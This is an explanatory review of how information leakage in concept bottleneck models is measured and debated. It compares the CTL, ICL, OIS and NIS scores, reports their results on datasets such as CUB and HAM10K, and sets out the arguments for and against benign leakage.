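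### Two scores based on mutual information

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the model's version of a concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. For a concept with true value cᵢ and representation ĉᵢ, and an answer *y*, it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(ĉᵢ; *y*) − *I*(cᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy, the total uncertainty about a variable. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

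ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(*H*(ĉᵢ)*H*(ĉⱼ)) − *I*(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(*H*(cᵢ)*H*(cⱼ)))

The averages over all concepts and all pairs give the model's overall CTL and ICL.

In the data of Mahinpei and colleagues, there are three independent concepts, and the answer is "yes" when at least two are true. The true value of concept 1 removes 19% of the uncertainty about the answer. If the model's representation of concept 1 takes four values and so also encodes concept 2, it removes 50%, and CTL₁ is the difference, 0.31. If the representation of concept 2 encodes only concept 2, ICL₁₂ is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

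The example also shows that the two kinds of leakage overlap. Information about concept 2 is information about the answer, so interconcept leakage raises the CTL. Likewise, when the answer reveals something about other concepts, the OIS can indirectly detect some concepts-task leakage.

Unlike the OIS, both new scores ignore missing information, but the CTL can be zero for a representation that loses some information about its concept and gains an equal amount from elsewhere. The ICL always lies between 0 and 1 for discrete values, but the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, so for probabilities and logits the result depends on the estimator. Parisini and colleagues used an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points.

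### How the OIS and NIS fared in later tests

Parisini and colleagues first computed the scores for hard CBMs with independently trained halves, which they regard as free of leakage by construction. The CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset, but the OIS was clearly above zero on all of them and about as high as for models that leaked substantially.

The OIS also counts missing information, so a hard CBM with imperfect concepts can score above zero, but this effect is small when the concepts are accurate. If each of three representations predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.99, the shortfall adds only about 0.01 to the OIS. Randomness in the helper networks adds more, as the test on hand-made representations showed.

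Hard CBMs may also leak some information. If an encoder mislabels "black wings" mainly in birds with black tails, its errors carry information about tails even though it outputs only 0 or 1. But these models' low CTL and ICL suggest that the effect was slight.

The OIS also varied widely when Parisini and colleagues computed it repeatedly for the same model. They compared two soft CBMs on 3dshapes that differed only in λ and had perfect concept and task accuracy. When every concept was set to its correct value, one matched a label predictor trained on true concepts, and the other fell 0.674 below it. The CTL and ICL clearly distinguished the two models, but the OIS was too uncertain to separate them. Averaging more runs would reduce the noise, but each run requires training a new set of helpers.

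The NIS did worse. It was high for every hard CBM, and in the paired comparisons it fell as leakage rose. The lack of a correction for the true labels may explain some of the high values, but not why the score fell when it should have risen.

The broadest test measured the correlation between each score and the harm done by interventions in soft and logit CBMs trained with a range of λ values. Parisini and colleagues defined harm as the gap between the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts and the model's accuracy after they corrected every concept. In the table, the number after each synthetic dataset sets how strongly its concepts depend on one another. HAM10K is a set of 6,498 skin-lesion images with 18 concepts.

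| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy(0.25) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy(0.75) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites(0) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites(4) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes(0) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes(5) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS on all eight datasets and was the only score with a statistically significant correlation on every one. The OIS correlation was significant on three. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform the OIS on all datasets, but the ICL had a lower correlation than the OIS on dSprites(0), dSprites(4) and 3dshapes(5). Two of those differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, too small to establish a ranking. The case for replacing the OIS therefore depends mainly on the CTL and is strongest on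 the two real datasets.

The OIS did better in a second test. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) withheld some properties relevant to the answer from the concept set. They measured how much a model's representations revealed about those properties beyond what the true concepts revealed. Across models, the rank correlation between this extra information and the OIS was 0.81 to 0.90 on four datasets and 0.66 on the fifth. DCI disentanglement had a weaker correlation on four of the five.

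These results are compatible because Parisini and colleagues tested whether a score tracks harm from interventions, while Almudévar and colleagues tested whether it tracks hidden information. The second test may also have been easier because it included three versions of a model with an explicit penalty on surplus information. Such a penalty removes information about labelled concepts and withheld properties together, so the OIS falls as information about the withheld properties is removed, even though it cannot measure that information directly.

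### Information that the concept set lacks

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure for the bottleneck as a whole:

*I*(*y*; ĉ | c) = *H*(*y* | c) − *H*(*y* | ĉ, c)

One leakage measure is the information that all the predicted concepts together provide about the answer once the true concepts are known. To estimate it, a researcher trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then compares their average log losses.

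The measure can detect information spread across several representations, which the CTL may miss because it is computed for each one separately. But the measure is zero whenever the true concepts fully determine the answer, so it is useful only for incomplete concept sets. In the three-concept example above, it would be zero despite a CTL₁ of 0.31.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data. The estimates generally fell as they reduced the leakage, but some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Random forests often produced negative estimates, while the boosted-tree method XGBoost rarely did. In a preliminary experiment with soft CBMs trained on synthetic data, leakage was lower at higher λ.

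### Which measure to use

Researchers have not settled on a standard. In 2026, Galliamov and colleagues still used the OIS and NIS as their leakage scores, despite the criticism from Parisini and colleagues the year before. The best choice depends on the question:

| Question | Measure | Labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Does a concept's representation contain surplus information about the answer? | CTL | Concepts and answers |
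| Does it contain surplus information about other concepts? | ICL, or the positive off-diagonal entries in the OIS difference matrix | Concepts |
| Does the whole bottleneck contain information about the answer that the true concepts lack? | Conditional information | Concepts and answers |
| Do corrections to concepts improve the answer? | Simulated interventions | Concepts and answers |

The NIS is hard to recommend for any of these, because a high value does not reliably indicate leakage.

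The CTL and ICL scores can also rank two models differently. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if at least one score is clearly higher and the other is not clearly lower. If one score is clearly higher and the other is clearly lower, their rule does not rank the models.

Vector representations limit the choice of leakage measure. A concept embedding model (CEM) has two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a mixture weighted by the predicted probability. An intervention selects one of the two. The bias in a mutual information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues advise against using the CTL and ICL for CEMs, which would mean subtracting a value for a single true label from a value for a vector. They instead compared CEMs by the uncorrected information in their vectors.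 The OIS still works for CEMs because an AUC has the same scale in both matrices.

Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs leak heavily but can still respond well to interventions. For such models, even a perfectly accurate leakage score would not be enough to decide whether the leakage should be removed.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, the first-listed author of the 2023 paper, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is necessary. This reverses the emphasis of the 2023 paper, which treated impurity as undesired information. Espinosa Zarlenga wrote the 2026 paper alone, so it is not evidence of what Bhatt or the other 2023 authors think.

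The argument starts from incomplete concept sets, which arise because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. If the labels for an animal classifier omit "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Designers must then accept lower accuracy or let the missing information leak into the model's concept representations.

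Models trained in the usual way tend to leak more when concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained soft CBMs at three levels of λ. Leakage was higher than with the complete concept set in 14 of 15 comparisons. At low λ, the models with missing concepts were about as accurate as those with all of them.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it does not interfere with the use of the concepts. Each representation must divide into a part that encodes the concept, which an intervention changes, and a residual part *R*, which an intervention leaves alone. Two conditions must then hold approximately:

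- **Sufficiency:** *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residual contains all the information about the answer *Y* that the input *X* provides beyond the true concepts *C*.
- **Localisation:** the concept part contributes as much information about the answer, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept does given the other true concepts.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

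*L*ᵢₙₜ = average error of *f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)) in predicting *y*

The expression inside *f* is the encoder's output after every concept is set to its true value, so the model learns to make predictions with corrected concepts. In an ordinary soft CBM, this is equivalent to training the label predictor on the true concepts, but in a model with a residual, the predictor also learns to use the remaining information.

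The link to sufficiency follows from the lowest achievable loss, which is *H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) if the label predictor is flexible enough. Training cannot change the first term, so it can lower this loss only by increasing the second, the information the residual adds about the label beyond what the concepts provide. The proof assumes that interventions leave the residual intact. It does not show that training will produce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes localisation to the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

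The main experiment used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM with one unit for each concept and 500 more with no assigned meaning. The comparison model was an independently trained soft CBM, which has little leakage.

| | Leaky hybrid CBM with *L*ᵢₙₜ | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid also had the better overall accuracy across interventions. To compare how the models used concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of these five units with the independent model. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the new term shared 2.01 with the independent model.

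These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions. They are weaker evidence that the hybrid makes predictions the same way as the independent model, because a list of the largest weights ignores the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The extra units also have no fixed range, so a small weight can multiply a large activation. Since both models have almost the same concept AUC, much of the 26-point gain in accuracy probably came through those units.

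The independent model is also a weak baseline. When Parisini and colleagues gave a more flexible label predictor the true values of 22 bird concepts, it reached 83.6%. The two studies may have used different sets of 22 concepts, but the difference suggests that much of the independent model's shortfall came from errors in concept prediction and its linear label predictor, and not only from the missing concepts.

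### The case against leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue for removing surplus information. Their model learns to predict each representation from the true concept value, and a penalty discourages anything in the representation that this value does not determine. The loss in task accuracy depended on how much information the concepts contained about the answer. On bird images, with concepts from twelve attribute groups, the strongest penalty reduced accuracy from 77.6% for an ordinary CBM to 73.5%. On MPI3D, a dataset of images of objects on a robotic arm, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9% because the concepts contained little information about the object's shape. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard such losses as a defect, since the lost accuracy had depended on hidden information.

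Leaked information matters most when a person has to check the model's answer. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts do not show. If the model encodes signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a clinician cannot see what the recommendation is really based on, and correcting the grade may change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to grade.

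A separate residual would solve the second problem but not the first. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are useful, and that with incomplete concepts even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The latter claim is doubtful. A hard CBM's prediction depends only on the listed concept values, so a user can reproduce even a wrong prediction from them. The leaky hybrid, however, can give different species labels to two birds with identical concept values.

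Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable without a measurable definition of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, offers a candidate definition. It defines a model as interpretable to a user if both reach the same results from the same inputs, after translation into the user's terms. By that definition, a user who sees only the 22 concepts can only partly interpret the hybrid.

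Barbiero and colleagues accept that well-controlled leakage about the answer can be useful when concepts are incomplete, but they consider interconcept leakage "always undesirable". The 2026 definition is closer to this view than the paper's title suggests. If another representation also encodes "black wings", the unit for "black wings" adds little new information about the answer, which violates localisation. The duplicate could help when the original prediction is poor, as Parisini and colleagues note, but it would remain after a user corrected that prediction.

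The two sides come closest to agreeing on where the extra information should go. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a future model with a separate variable for task-relevant information outside the concept set, similar to the hybrid's extra units. Espinosa Zarlenga's results support this separation. On an animal dataset with only 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained soft CBMs with the new loss beat the independent model before any intervention, but their accuracy dropped as interventions overwrote the leaked information.

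Good results under intervention can be misleading. In some CEMs trained with interventions, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector for a concept's correct value contained more information about the answer than the vector for the incorrect value. Choosing the correct vector then helps partly because it adds this extra information. They found this effect on TabularToy and the bird data but not on three other datasets.

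The defence does not resolve the safety concerns. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely impair interventions when the data change and can make shortcuts easier to learn, but sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks. The definition of benign leakage does not exclude shortcuts. If a background shade helps predict the answer in the training data beyond what the concepts reveal, sufficiency requires the residual to encode it, just as it would a missing concept. A team that adds a residual channel therefore needs to test the model on data where likely shortcuts no longer predict the answer.
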